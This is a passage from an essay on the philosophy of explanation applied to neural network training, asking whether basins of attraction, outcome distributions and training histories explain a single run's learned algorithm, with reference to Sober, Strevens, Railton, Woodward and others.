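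Small networks that learn modular addition would be good candidates for a direct test, because their initial weights give some information about which frequencies survive. The experimenters would need a training recipe that produces two algorithms in similar shares of runs. They would also need to decide in advance how to tell the algorithms apart, preferably by deleting or altering circuits. From each of many starting points, they would make pairs of copies separated by a distance ε, with ε ranging from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁷, and train both copies in each pair on the same batches until their algorithms stopped changing. Then f(ε) would be the share of pairs at separation ε that ended with different algorithms.

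If f were 0.3 at the largest separation, it would fall to less than one in a million at the smallest with a smooth boundary, but only to about 0.1 with an exponent of 0.08. With 1,000 pairs at each separation, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, small enough to tell these results apart. Measuring f for the vanished neurons in the same runs would show whether algorithms are more predictable than destinations.

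A flat line would not rule out thin stripes. To look for riddling, the experimenters could disturb settled networks and train them further, as in the test for attractors among the grammar and addition networks. If the basins are riddled, some of these networks should switch algorithms no matter how small the disturbance, though the switches might be rare and take a long time. The experimenters would also need to find a chaotic attractor with places that push runs away, as Ly and Gong did in the four-weight network.

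If basins of algorithms did turn out to be riddled, a run that reached A would still have done so because it started in A's basin. But its initial weights, rounded to any number of digits, would also match those of runs that reach B, even if the shares of runs reaching A and B were perfectly stable. We therefore couldn't explain that one run by saying something like "the first circuit started out stronger."

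## Explaining one run and explaining the distribution of runs

Suppose a hypothetical recipe for training networks to form English questions produces the hierarchical rule in 70% of runs and the linear rule in 30%, and the run with seed 17 learned the linear rule. We can ask why seed 17 learned the linear rule, or why 30% of runs do. If the basins of the two rules are as finely intermixed as the ones Ly and Gong describe, we may have no way to tell which basin seed 17 started in except to train it, but the 30% rate could still have a simple explanation.

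### Questions with an alternative in mind

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued that to ask why something happened is to ask why it happened rather than some alternative. His example, retold in the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, is a probably invented story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocery shops.

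Philosophers now commonly accept that most or all explanations involve such contrasts, as Gijsbers (2011) notes in *Explanation and determination*. For seed 17, the kind of evidence we need depends on the contrast.

| Question | Alternative | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did seed 17 turn out linear? | the same run turning out hierarchical | whatever put this run on the linear side |
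| Why did seed 17 turn out linear when seed 18 didn't? | both runs turning out the same | a difference between the two runs |
| Why do 30% of runs turn out linear? | 5% or 60% doing so | where the basins lie and how starting points spread over them |
| Why did seed 17 learn one of these two rules? | learning neither | the data and the architecture |

The training mix, in which a tenth of the copied statements were right-branching, may explain why 30% of runs turn out linear rather than 5%. But the mix alone can't explain why seed 17 turned out linear, because seed 18 trained on the same mix and turned out hierarchical. Seed 17's initial weights also can't explain why 30% of runs turn out linear.

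The last row shows that a recipe can explain some facts about a single run. If every run of this recipe learns one of the two rules, we don't need seed 17's initial weights to explain why that run didn't learn a third rule.

### Can selection explain one animal's traits?

Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1980s about a similar distinction between explaining a population and explaining its members. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entry requirement explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not how any of them learned to. Sober thought that natural selection, similarly, can explain why all the animals in a population have a trait, but not why a particular animal has it.

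Karen Neander replied in 1988 and 1995 that selection does more than filter, because it is cumulative. It spreads the early steps towards a complex trait, so the next useful mutation is more likely to occur in an animal that already has them. A reading requirement for entry doesn't similarly make anyone more likely to learn to read.

Sober's 1995 reply used a small family tree, which Birch (2012) reconstructs in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*. One single-parent organism has trait B and dies childless. Another has trait G and leaves two offspring, which inherit G. Selection for G explains why one parent had offspring and the other didn't. But if selection had favoured B, the two offspring would either have had G anyway or never have existed. They wouldn't have had B in either case, so Sober concluded that selection doesn't explain why they have G rather than B.

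Selection can't explain the 70%, because hierarchical runs didn't come to outnumber linear ones over generations. Training runs with different seeds don't compete or reproduce. Seed 18's success doesn't affect seed 17, and no run inherits its weights from another.

Researchers sometimes select runs after training, and then Sober's classroom example applies exactly. Zhong and colleagues' filter explains why every network on the map of Clocks and Pizzas is circular, but it didn't make any of them circular.

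Sober's argument about the offspring carries over less well to training. It assumes that an organism couldn't have had a different parent, so changing the selection pressure tends to remove the individual we were asking about. In training, we can change the data and start again from seed 17's initial weights, so we can test whether seed 17 would have been hierarchical with different data.

Suppose we retrain from the same 100 starting points without the right-branching statements, and the linear share falls from 30% to 10%. At least 20 of the 30 linear runs must have switched. Seed 17 might still be among the ten or fewer that stay linear, and if so, the right-branching statements don't explain its rule. Zhao and colleagues found some runs that followed the linear rule even when every copied statement was centre-embedded. So even if the right-branching statements explain why there are extra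 linear runs, and seed 17 is a linear run, it doesn't follow that they explain seed 17. Helgeson (2012), in *Why you have one trait rather than another*, makes a similar complaint about Sober's critics, who chain explanations together without noticing how contrasts behave in such a chain.

The biological comparison works better inside a run, because circuits do compete. The network corresponds to the population and its circuits to the members. In the networks of Ding and colleagues, for example, only a few frequencies survived training. Competition can help explain why the finished network contains the circle of frequency 7 and not the one of frequency 5, though it doesn't explain why the first circle has frequency 7. Sober would call which circles the network contains a fact about a population. That fact is also what we wanted to know about the network, so even on his strict view, competition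 between circuits can explain the algorithm of a single run.

Neander's point has a rough counterpart in training. Circuits don't reproduce, but the ones that form early can change which ones are able to form later. Singh and colleagues found, for example, that a partly developed memorizing strategy supplies a component that in-context learning needs.

In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng thinks the two sides in biology are partly answering different questions. Those who say selection explains an individual's traits want to explain a whole fact, while their opponents want to explain one contrast within it. Cheng considers both questions legitimate but rejects the claim that selection never explains an individual's traits, citing cases such as symbiosis and genes that pass between organisms without reproduction.

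### When changing one thing isn't enough

Birch attacks a different part of Sober's argument, the test for what counts as relevant. Sober assumes that selection for G explains why an organism has G rather than B only if the organism would have had B under the opposite selection. Birch's counterexample is a traveller stuck in London because leaves block the line there and train drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves alone nor ending the strike alone would get the traveller to Paris, so by Sober's test neither the leaves nor the strike explains why the traveller is still in London.

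The same thing could happen with seed 17. Its hierarchical circuit might start out weak and its early batches might contain few centre-embedded statements, with either being enough to make the run linear. Changing only the initial weights would then still give a linear run, and so would changing only the batches. An experimenter who varies one source of chance at a time might conclude that neither matters.

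Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens. One first explains how the actual outcome came about, then constructs the most plausible story in which the alternative happens, and looks for the events that have to change to get from one story to the other. Strevens calls these "switching events". In the most plausible story where seed 17 turns out hierarchical, both the weights and the batches change, so both belong in the explanation. Applying this procedure to training requires trying combinations of changes and deciding which changes are small enough to count as plausible.

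### Is an unlikely result harder to explain?

Seed 17 got the less common result, which Carl Hempel's model of explanation can't explain. Hempel, whose work dominated the subject in the 1960s, thought an explanation had to show that the outcome could be expected with practical certainty. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrates this with glandular fever, in which 99% of patients develop swollen lymph glands. Hempel's model can explain why a patient gets the swelling, but not why one of the other 1% doesn't.

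By this standard, we can't explain why seed 17 turned out linear. We can hardly explain why seed 18 turned out hierarchical either, because a 70% chance is not practical certainty. Facts about groups of runs can meet the standard, though. The chance that at least one of ten runs turns out linear is 97%, and the chance that between 60 and 80 of 100 runs turn out hierarchical is about 98%. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, defends Hempel's demand against later critics with a similar example, in which a fair coin's high chance of landing tails at least once in ten tosses explains why it does.

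Hempel also required us to use the narrowest relevant group we know of. If Jones has had glandular fever before without any swelling, and 90% of such patients don't swell the second time either, then we should expect no swelling. Similarly, if we found that seed 17's initial weights had a feature that leads to the linear rule in 95% of runs, we could explain its outcome.

In 1969 Richard Jeffrey argued that we explain a chance outcome by understanding the process that produced it, and that this explanation is the same whatever the outcome. Seeds 17 and 18 would then have the same explanation, a description of how training works and how often it produces each rule. But an account that fits both runs equally well can't explain why they differ. Jeffrey accepted this, and thought it strained to speak of knowing why a chance outcome turned out one way rather than another. He made an exception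 for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain.

Railton agrees with Jeffrey that likely and unlikely outcomes can be explained equally well, and sees no reason for the exception. If a truly random wheel has 99 red stops and one black one, it would be odd if we could explain its stopping on red but not on black. Railton's main example is the decay of a uranium atom. The probability of decay in any short interval is tiny, but physics provides it and explains where it comes from. According to Railton, once we add that this atom did decay, nothing remains to be explained.

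Railton's defence of improbable outcomes doesn't help us explain seed 17, because it applies only to outcomes that happen by chance, such as the uranium atom's decay. He writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." If the 1% of patients without swelling had some hidden condition from the outset, the figure of 99% would only describe how common that condition is. Training is also deterministic once we fix the seed and every other random influence. For Railton, the 30% figure for linear outcomes then describes how the starting points are distributed and had no part in making seed 17 linear.

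Strevens, in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000), argues that a theory explains an outcome better when it gives that outcome a higher probability. His evidence is from the history of statistical physics, where scientists valued theories that made the observed behaviour of matter very probable. On this view, the 70% result in our example would be somewhat better explained than the 30% one, and the overall split among many runs would be better explained than either. *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* (2022) responds with cases from biology in which it finds that scientists preferred theories whose probabilities were correct, whether or not they were high.

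Our recipe suggests how to reconcile these views. A theory that gives every run a 90% chance of turning out linear makes seed 17's linear result much more probable than a theory that gives each run a 30% chance. But if 30 of 100 runs are linear, the first theory makes that split extremely improbable. The correct probability for one run also makes the split among 100 runs likely, so the two standards agree about the distribution and can disagree only about the single run.

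### Fine stripes and steady shares

If training is deterministic, what makes a probability of 30% more than a count of how the runs happened to turn out? Strevens answers this question for deterministic systems in general in *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), and more briefly in *Probability Out Of Determinism*.

The standard example is a wheel of fortune with equal red and black sections. How fast someone spins it determines where it stops. A slightly faster spin changes the result from red to black, and a slightly faster one still changes it back to red. If we color each speed by its outcome, we get a row of thin red and black stripes. Any small range of speeds that covers several stripes contains about as much red as black, so people with weak arms and people with strong arms both get red about half the time.

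Strevens calls this property microconstancy. In every small, but not too small, neighbourhood of starting conditions, the same proportion of those conditions leads to a given outcome. He calls this proportion the strike ratio. If a third of the wheel's sections were red, the strike ratio for red would be a third. We also need the actual starting conditions to be spread almost evenly within each neighbourhood, which Strevens calls macroperiodicity.

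The share then follows in one line. Divide all the starting conditions into small neighbourhoods U, each with the same strike ratio p, and let P(U) be the chance that a trial starts in U. If the spread is flat within U, a fraction p of the trials that start there have the outcome. Adding up the neighbourhoods gives

share = sum over U of P(U) · p = p

because the chances P(U) add up to 1. It doesn't matter which neighbourhoods are more popular than others.

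Suppose that seed 17's rule depends on a single initial weight x, and that the basins form stripes along x. Hierarchical stripes 0.007 wide alternate with linear stripes 0.003 wide. We draw x from a bell curve centred on the middle of a linear stripe.

| Standard deviation of x | Share of runs that turn out linear |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.0% |
| 0.005 | 30.4% |
| 0.002 | 54.7% |

The share stays close to 30% unless the whole bell curve is not much wider than a stripe. But if we measure seed 17's weight only to the nearest 0.1, we learn nothing about its rule, because every interval of that size contains ten stripes of each kind. Thinner stripes make a single run harder to predict and make the overall share depend less on how we draw the initial weights. So intermixing can prevent us from explaining seed 17's result while giving us a very good explanation of the 30%.

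In the toy network of two competing circuits, by contrast, large basins made every run predictable from the two initial strengths. But the share of runs reaching each outcome changed with the range of those strengths, so explaining the shares requires knowing how the starting points are distributed.

Strevens has to argue from human physiology that people's wheel spins and coin tosses are spread smoothly enough. Training normally needs no such argument, because engineers program the computer to draw initial weights from a smooth distribution, such as a bell curve. Further runs will draw from the same distribution, so we can expect about 30% of the next 500 seeds to turn out linear too.

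Strevens insists on this kind of robustness because some frequencies are flukes. Suppose an urn holds equal numbers of red and white balls but, by luck, 90% of 10,000 draws come out red. The 90% is accurate for those draws, but we wouldn't expect it in the next 500. An explanation of our 30% should likewise apply to runs that nobody has trained.

Microconstancy can also explain why the outcomes of different runs are independent. The outcomes of two successive spins are independent as long as the pairs of speeds are spread smoothly, even if fast spins tend to follow fast spins. If the stripes are thin enough, the same would hold for two runs with similar initial weights.

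### Does the detail help?

Someone could also explain why 30 of 100 runs were linear by listing all 100 sets of initial weights and working out where each one leads. Strevens thinks this is a worse explanation than one from microconstancy, since nearly everything on the list makes no difference to the overall result. Gijsbers argues instead that if an event was determined, an explanation that shows how it was determined is always better.

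They test their views on finches in the Galápagos, whose average beak size increased after a drought. Strevens would explain the increase by the advantage large beaks gave in cracking tough nuts. Gijsbers points out that a few large-beaked birds might have narrowly escaped predators, and that if they hadn't, the average would have fallen. Someone who wants to understand what happened on that island that year should want to know about those escapes.

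Garfinkel's contrasts remove much of the disagreement. The full list is hard to improve on as an explanation of why exactly 30 of these 100 runs were linear rather than 26, and it would no longer explain this if four of the runs were left out. But it doesn't explain why another hundred seeds would also give about 30. Strevens explains that better, and it is usually what researchers want to know when they compare recipes.

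### Mixtures that vary from place to place

Riddled basins don't have to be microconstant. Their holes could take up half of one neighbourhood and a millionth of the next. The holes also take up a smaller share of neighbourhoods close to the attractor than of those far away.

Lebesgue's density theorem also rules out any mixture of basins that keeps a constant ratio at every scale. It implies that as we zoom in on almost any point of a basin with positive volume, that basin's share of the neighbourhood approaches 100%. This is true even of riddled basins, although we may have to zoom in extremely far to see it. Microconstancy is still possible because it only requires a constant ratio at one small scale.

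If the ratio varies across the starting region, the share of runs that reach the linear rule depends on where runs start, even when the basins are intermixed. Suppose that 10% of points in one half of the region lead to the linear rule, and 50% in the other half do. With runs spread evenly over both halves, we get our 30%. If a change to the initialization puts 80% of runs in the first half, the linear share drops to 18%. This can happen even if the basins are riddled in both halves.

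An experimenter could tell these cases apart by training pairs of networks throughout the starting region, drawing both networks' initial weights in each pair from the same small neighbourhood. If the ratio is 70 to 30 everywhere, the two networks learn different rules in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs. In the region with two unequal halves, the average is (18% + 50%)/2 = 34%. Any variation in the ratio brings the figure below 42%, and 1,000 pairs would be enough to distinguish 34% from 42%.

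The existing measurements aren't enough to answer this. Ly and Gong's test, which flips single bits, gives the ratio around only one set of initial weights, and the destinations may not correspond to different algorithms.

### Three views of what to explain

Someone who works on training recipes could reasonably say that only the distribution is worth explaining. "17" is an arbitrary label, and no one can use an explanation of seed 17 to train a better network. The share of runs that reach each algorithm holds for seeds nobody has tried and changes with the recipe. Gijsbers, who defends detailed explanations of single events, admits that scientists seldom look for them and usually want general patterns. If the basins are microconstant, about 70% of tiny changes to seed 17's initial weights would have made it hierarchical. Thousands of switching events would then be possible, and nothing would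 make one more important than the rest.

This view is less convincing when there is only one run. A company that trains a large model once and releases it has no distribution of runs to look at, and its customers use only that model. If the model doesn't follow the hierarchical rule, the fact that 70% of such models do doesn't explain why this one differs.

Others would say that such a model needs its own history. The run was determined, so something made it linear, and two runs may have become linear in different ways. One could have followed the linear rule from early on, while another wavered between the rules for most of training, as some of Qin and colleagues' runs did. Researchers can investigate this by returning to saved copies of the network, changing something and training again. If swapping a few batches around step 2,000 reliably makes seed 17 hierarchical, and the same swap at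 step 4,000 does nothing, they have learned what could have changed the outcome, and when. That explains the run even if no other seed has a similar history. This approach works only if some changes matter much more than others, which may not be true early in training.

A defender of basins would reply that basins can explain both a single run and the distribution of runs. Once we know where the boundary between basins is, we can use seed 17's initial weights to explain that run, or the whole distribution of initial weights to explain the share of runs that reach each algorithm. In the toy network with equal growth rates, the rule that the stronger circuit wins explained both. If all starting points led to one algorithm, we could explain the result without the initial weights. Philosophers call this an equilibrium explanation.

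I find no fault with this reply as long as someone can describe the boundary without first training the runs.

Saying that "seed 17 started in the linear basin" only repeats that seed 17 turned out linear, unless the basin can be described without referring to how the run ended. He and colleagues give such a description for their simplified neurons, and Ding and colleagues give part of one, based on a frequency's initial signal.

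For seed 17, researchers could look for a feature of the initial weights that predicts which rule the run learns, then use it to make predictions for new seeds before training them. If 95% of runs with the feature learn the linear rule, and changing the feature changes the rule, the feature explains most of what happened to seed 17. If only 32% do, the basin account explains the distribution of runs but almost nothing about this one.

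## Whether phase and basin accounts are causal explanations

We could know which feature of seed 17's initial weights put it in the linear basin and still know nothing about the thousands of training steps that followed. An etiological explanation should describe how something came about, so an account that leaves out the whole path of training may not qualify as one. Philosophers have argued about a similar question since 1983, mostly using an example from biology.

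### Many histories, one result

*Equilibrium explanation* (Sober, 1983) discusses Ronald Fisher's explanation of why populations have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation has 600 males and 400 females, who together produce 1,200 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so males average two offspring and females three. A couple with four sons can expect eight grandchildren, while a couple with four daughters can expect twelve. If the tendency to have daughters is heritable, it will spread, and females will become less rare.

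If x is the share of males in the population and s is the share of sons among a couple's children, the couple's expected number of grandchildren is proportional to

s/x + (1 − s)/(1 − x)

When x is above 1/2, couples with only daughters do best, and when x is below 1/2, couples with only sons do. At 1/2 the formula gives 2 for every s, so having more of either sex gives no advantage. If sons and daughters take the same parental resources to raise, a population that starts with both sexes should move towards equal numbers of each.

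According to *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation* (Skow 2017), Sober thought a causal explanation of a population's sex ratio would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present state. It might start from the ratio in the year 1000 and show how that led to the ratio in 1100, and so on. Fisher's argument instead shows that the ratio would be 1:1 today after any of a huge number of histories, without identifying which one happened. Sober concluded that it explains the ratio but isn't a causal explanation.

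The toy network of two competing circuits is similar when r = 2.5 and s = 1. Every run that starts with any of the first circuit ends with that circuit alone. We don't need to know the initial weights, or whether the second circuit was ahead for a while, to explain why a finished network uses the first.

### Leaving out the path

Strevens thinks explanations like Fisher's are causal. One example from his 2008 book *Depth*, quoted in Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, is a ball released on the lip of a basin. The ball ends up at the lowest point wherever on the lip it starts. The explanation describes this particular ball's descent, but so abstractly that the description fits every other possible descent too. In a short 2011 summary of the book, also titled *Depth*, Strevens gives the general principle that a causal explanation should include only what makes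 a difference to whether the event happens. The ball's path makes no difference to where it ends up, so the explanation should leave the path out.

Jaakko Kuorikoski also rejects Sober's conclusion. *Rethinking Explanation* (Persson and Ylikoski 2007) summarizes his argument that an equilibrium model can explain something only if it picks out causally relevant properties of the system. In Fisher's case, heredity is one such property, because the sex ratio corrects itself only if the tendency to have daughters runs in families.

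Suárez and Deulofeu (2019), in *Equilibrium Explanation as Structural Non-Mechanistic Explanations*, defend a non-causal view. They argue that the mathematical structure of a model explains how some bacteria persist in the human body for a lifetime. Part of their argument is that the equilibrium is robust to interventions at every level, which leaves no role for causes. That argument doesn't carry over well to training, because a result can be robust to changes in a system's state and still depend on the forces acting on it. In the toy network at r = 2.5, changing the circuits' strengths partway through training won't change the final result, unless the first circuit's strength is set to exactly zero. But lowering r to 1.2 can change it.

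Skow's reply to Sober separates the reason why something happened from the reason why that first reason counts as one. A rock hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second because someone dropped it from a height of one metre. The law relating height to speed explains why the height matters, but it isn't another cause of the impact. Similarly, Skow says, the sex ratio is 1:1 because the population was never all male or all female, and Fisher's argument explains why that weak condition is enough.

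In the toy network with equal growth rates, a run ends in the first circuit because it started with *a* greater than *b*. The equation for the logarithm of *a*/*b* explains why that difference matters. A good explanation of why the run reached the first circuit gives both the starting strengths and the equation.

Pendergraft adds that an equilibrium explanation can include very little about where a system started, but it must include something about the forces that move it. Otherwise it shows only that the system somehow gets from these starting points to this end state, which Strevens would call a black box. A map that only colours starting points by the circuit that wins would be a black box in this sense. Musat and colleagues went further by proposing how the circuits on their map help and hinder each other.

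### When there is more than one basin

Sober distinguished between global equilibria, which a system reaches from any starting point, and local equilibria, which it reaches only from a certain range of starting points. An explanation of a local equilibrium has to state that range.

Pendergraft illustrates this with Sober's model of a population with two traits, A and B, in which selection favours whichever trait is rarer, so the population settles at a stable mixture. If selection instead favours the more common trait, the mixture becomes a tipping point. With the tipping point at 50%, a population that starts with 60% A ends up all A, and one that starts with 40% A ends up all B. The first population would still have ended up all A from many other starting points, but only from those above 50%.

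Whether we need the starting point also depends on the contrast we want to explain. In the toy network at r = 1.2, a run that starts with a = 0.01 ends in the first circuit as long as b starts below about 0.028. To explain why the run reached the first circuit rather than the second, we need to say that b started below this limit, but we don't need its exact value. Given that the run ended in the first circuit, we don't need the starting strengths to explain why that circuit levelled off at a strength of 1.2 rather than 0.6.

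If basins are as finely intermixed as Ly and Gong suggest, no range of initial weights guarantees that a run reaches a particular algorithm, so an equilibrium explanation of a single run would be no simpler than a full history of that run.

For a basin account to explain a network's algorithm, training must also have lasted long enough to reach the attractor. If the only attractor is pair retrieval, the account can't explain why a network still uses pair inference partway through training. Potochnik's *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives a similar example, in which the temperature of an office explains the temperature of a cup of coffee that has been sitting there for hours, but wouldn't if someone had poured the coffee a minute ago.

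### A sweep as an experiment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes James Woodward's 2003 theory of causation, in which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability distribution. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C. A causal explanation needs a generalization linking C to E, the actual value of C, and an account of how E would have differed if C had been different. It doesn't need to trace the path from C to E. For example, doctors can learn from a randomized trial that a drug causes recovery without knowing how the drug works.

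A hyperparameter sweep fits this theory well. The experimenter chooses the setting, and the computer draws the seeds independently of that choice. Here E is the algorithm a run reaches, and its probability distribution is the outcome distribution. Raising r from 1 to 1.2 in the toy network increases the first circuit's share from 50% to about 85%, so r is a cause of the share. An experimenter could discover this without knowing the equations by training enough seeds. The fitted border between Clocks and Pizzas could support a causal claim about the attention rate in the same way, even if the proposed explanation for it is wrong.

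But the intervention has to change one thing at a time. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared full with constant attention, the learning rate and weight decay also differed, so any of the three could have contributed to the differences they found. Park and colleagues gave wider networks fewer training steps to keep total computation constant. Their sweep shows the causal effect of width at a fixed computing budget, not at a fixed number of steps.

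Discarding runs after training can also mislead. Zhong and colleagues mapped only networks with circular embeddings. Suppose that 100 runs at each of two attention rates gave these invented results:

| Attention rate | Circular Pizzas | Circular Clocks | Other networks | Pizza share among circular runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 10 | 70 | 67% |
| High | 20 | 40 | 40 | 33% |

The number of Pizzas is the same at both attention rates, but the higher rate produced more Clocks and fewer networks of unknown type. A map of only the circular runs would wrongly show this effect as a shift from Pizza to Clock.

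A causal generalization may also hold only over a limited range. Hooke's law, the Encyclopedia's example, correctly gives the force of a stretched spring until it is stretched too far. Likewise, a border fitted to networks of certain widths may not hold at other widths. Cui and colleagues calculated their border instead of fitting it. It describes how the lowest-loss solution would change with more data, but training may not reach that solution.

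A sweep over width can show how width affects the distribution of outcomes, but it doesn't define what would have happened to a particular run in a wider network. We can retrain seed 17 from the same initial weights at a different learning rate, but a network twice as wide has extra weights whose initial values we would have to choose.

### Causes that depend on everything else

Woodward later pointed out, in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), that some true causal claims would fail if the circumstances had been slightly different. If Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it, the bottle would probably also have shattered in a slightly stronger wind. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, Billy throws, and the bottle shatters. The scratch made a difference, but only because of the promise. Woodward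 calls the link between the scratch and the shattering sensitive, and the link between Suzy's throw and the shattering relatively insensitive.

Woodward borrowed the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined writing a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. Other applicants then take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. Without the letter, those children would never have been born, and so would never have died. The letter is therefore a cause of their deaths under Lewis's theory, though it would be strange to mention it when explaining one of those deaths.

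Small changes early in training may be like Lewis's letter. Kwok and colleagues found that altering one weight at the start could send two copies of a network to different loss basins. The alteration was a cause of where the altered copy ended up, because without it that copy would have followed the other. But with a different batch order, the same alteration might have led somewhere else, so it can be true that the alteration caused the outcome and still be a poor explanation of it.

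Woodward also asks whether a causal relationship holds in most of the circumstances that could have occurred, given some way of weighting them. For a training recipe, these circumstances are the initializations that different seeds produce, weighted by their probability. The claim that the toy recipe leads to the first circuit holds for every seed at r = 2.5 and for about 85% of seeds at r = 1.2. The outcome distribution therefore measures how sensitive the claim is to the choice of seed.

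Sensitivity also depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Suzy's throw is a much less sensitive cause of the bottle breaking at all than of it breaking into exactly these pieces. Ly and Gong's lists of vanished neurons are similarly precise, so the initial weights could be a very sensitive cause of those lists but a much less sensitive cause of which algorithm the run reaches.

In Woodward's view, breaking a sensitive connection into less sensitive links makes it easier to understand. For example, Suzy's scratch triggered Billy's promise, the promise led Billy to throw, and the throw shattered the bottle. Tracing the path of training could help in the same way. Perhaps an early batch strengthened one attention head, which then reduced the error that would have driven a rival's growth. Experimenters could test each link separately by changing a saved copy of the network and continuing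 its training.

### Do the variables have to be parts?

David Kaplan and Carl Craver set a stricter standard in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if elements of the model plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism responsible for it. Otherwise, the model just redescribes the phenomenon.

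One of the models they discuss, the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, is itself a basin account. It describes people wagging both index fingers. At slow speeds they can move their fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, but as they speed up they switch to moving them in mirror image. The model tracks φ, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles:

φ′ = −A sin φ − 2B sin 2φ

Mirror-image movement corresponds to φ = 0 and parallel movement to φ = 180°. Both are attractors when B/A is above 1/4. Moving faster lowers this ratio, and below 1/4 only mirror-image movement is stable. The equation predicts the switch, but none of φ, A and B stands for an identified part of the body, such as a muscle or a neuron. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the model describes the switch without explaining it.

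When we apply this standard to training, the variables in an explanation of how a circuit came about have to match the process that built it. A diagram of the finished circuit only shows how the network computes its answers. The equations of He and colleagues do well by this standard because their magnitudes and phases can be read off the weights and their growth rates follow from the training rule. Ding and colleagues measured their signals in the embedding, but nobody has shown that the fitted coefficients represent real influences between circles. The border between Clocks and Pizzas has no variables inside the network, so Kaplan and Craver would presumably call it a description.

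Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defended a different kind of explanation in 2014. As the Encyclopedia explains, magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical points, though their molecules are very different. The mathematical technique of renormalization shows why most molecular details make no difference, while features such as symmetry and the number of dimensions do. A detailed account of one magnet's parts wouldn't explain why fluids behave the same way. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that an explanation from dynamical neuroscience also fits Batterman's account and can't fit the mechanists'.

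Similar patterns appear in training. Networks with different architectures, trained on different tasks, first generalize and then memorize. Listing the circuits in each network wouldn't explain why they all do this. An explanation of Batterman and Rice's kind has to show that the differences between the networks don't matter, and reproducing the pattern in a toy model isn't enough to show that. Luo and colleagues came closer by showing that training recipes with different hyperparameters behave alike if they share two coordinates that combine those hyperparameters, though only for infinitely wide networks.

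Mechanists can accept much of this. Kaplan argues in *Moving parts* that dynamical models describe how the activities in a mechanism unfold over time, so they don't need a separate theory of explanation. The Encyclopedia also raises the possibility that renormalization is a way of discarding irrelevant causal details, in which case the remaining explanation might still be causal.

The Encyclopedia describes a related dispute over the Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey, which are closely related to the toy network's equations. Lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies have little in common physically, so Strevens considers the equations a shallow explanation unless we add what makes each pair of species follow them. Potochnik objects that biologists are happy to use the equations without this addition. Strevens's demand is reasonable for circuits. We can use the toy equations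 to work out what happens if two circuits each hold back the other more than themselves, but we can only find out whether real circuits do this by studying the gradients.

Optimality models explain a trait as the best available solution to some problem. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, makes the stronger claim that many of them explain without accurately representing the causes. According to Rice's *Leveraging Distortions* (2022), Jay Odenbaugh has objected that Rice's main examples of non-causal explanation can all be read as giving some causal information. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues resembles an optimality model because it treats a network's behaviour as the best trade-off between fit and complexity. It may explain why memorizing tends to come later, but it leaves out at least one cause, the speed at which induction heads learn.

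### Pushing a ball or removing its valley

Biologists also use basins to explain how cells with the same genes become different types. In the 1950s Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. James Ferrell revised this picture in *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape* (2012). In his model of a cell that changes type in response to a chemical signal, the signal makes the cell's present valley disappear rather than branch, and the cell rolls into another one. Removing the signal needn't bring the cell back, even if the old valley returns.

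A cell could also change type if something pushed it over the ridge into the next valley while the landscape stayed the same. The toy network shows the difference. Suppose a run at r = 1.2 has settled in the second circuit, at a = 0 and b = 1. To push it into the other basin without changing the recipe, we would have to raise a to about 0.64. Or we could raise r to 2.5. The second circuit is then no longer an attractor, and even a trace of the first will grow until it takes over. If we then lower r back to 1.2, the run stays in the first circuit. To make that circuit unstable, we would have to lower r below 0.5.

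Changing the seed can start a run in a different basin of the same landscape, at least if the order of the data stays fixed. Changing the recipe can alter the landscape, or only where runs start. Experimenters could distinguish these cases by taking networks that have settled under the old recipe and continuing to train them under the new one. The networks should stay where they are if only the starting points have changed, and leave, though perhaps slowly, if the old attractor has disappeared.

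Ferrell also modelled neighbouring cells that inhibit one another. In that model, one valley does split into two, as Waddington imagined. Similarly, when the inhibition between circuits rises from 1/2 to 2 in the toy network with equal growth rates, two outcomes replace the single blended one.

### The history of a network

Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who study only finished networks can easily mistake a plausible story for an explanation. A feature of a finished network may be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that was never useful. Saphra recommends repeating an analysis on copies saved during training to see whether the interpretation still makes sense.

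Saphra's example is joint work with Juneja and colleagues on clusters of text classifiers. They couldn't tell from the final networks whether one cluster consisted of slower runs that would later join the other. Only the copies saved during training gave evidence that runs can get trapped.

This is consistent with Strevens's view that a causal explanation should leave out a path that makes no difference. Saphra and colleagues used the paths as evidence that basins existed, and an explanation of why a run ended in one cluster then didn't need to repeat every step. An explanation of leftovers, however, must include the history. In the simplified networks of He and colleagues, for example, some neurons kept traces of losing frequencies until weight decay removed them. A basin account can explain which frequency won, but to explain why a trace of another remains, we have to say that it grew earlier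 and that weight decay hasn't yet removed it.

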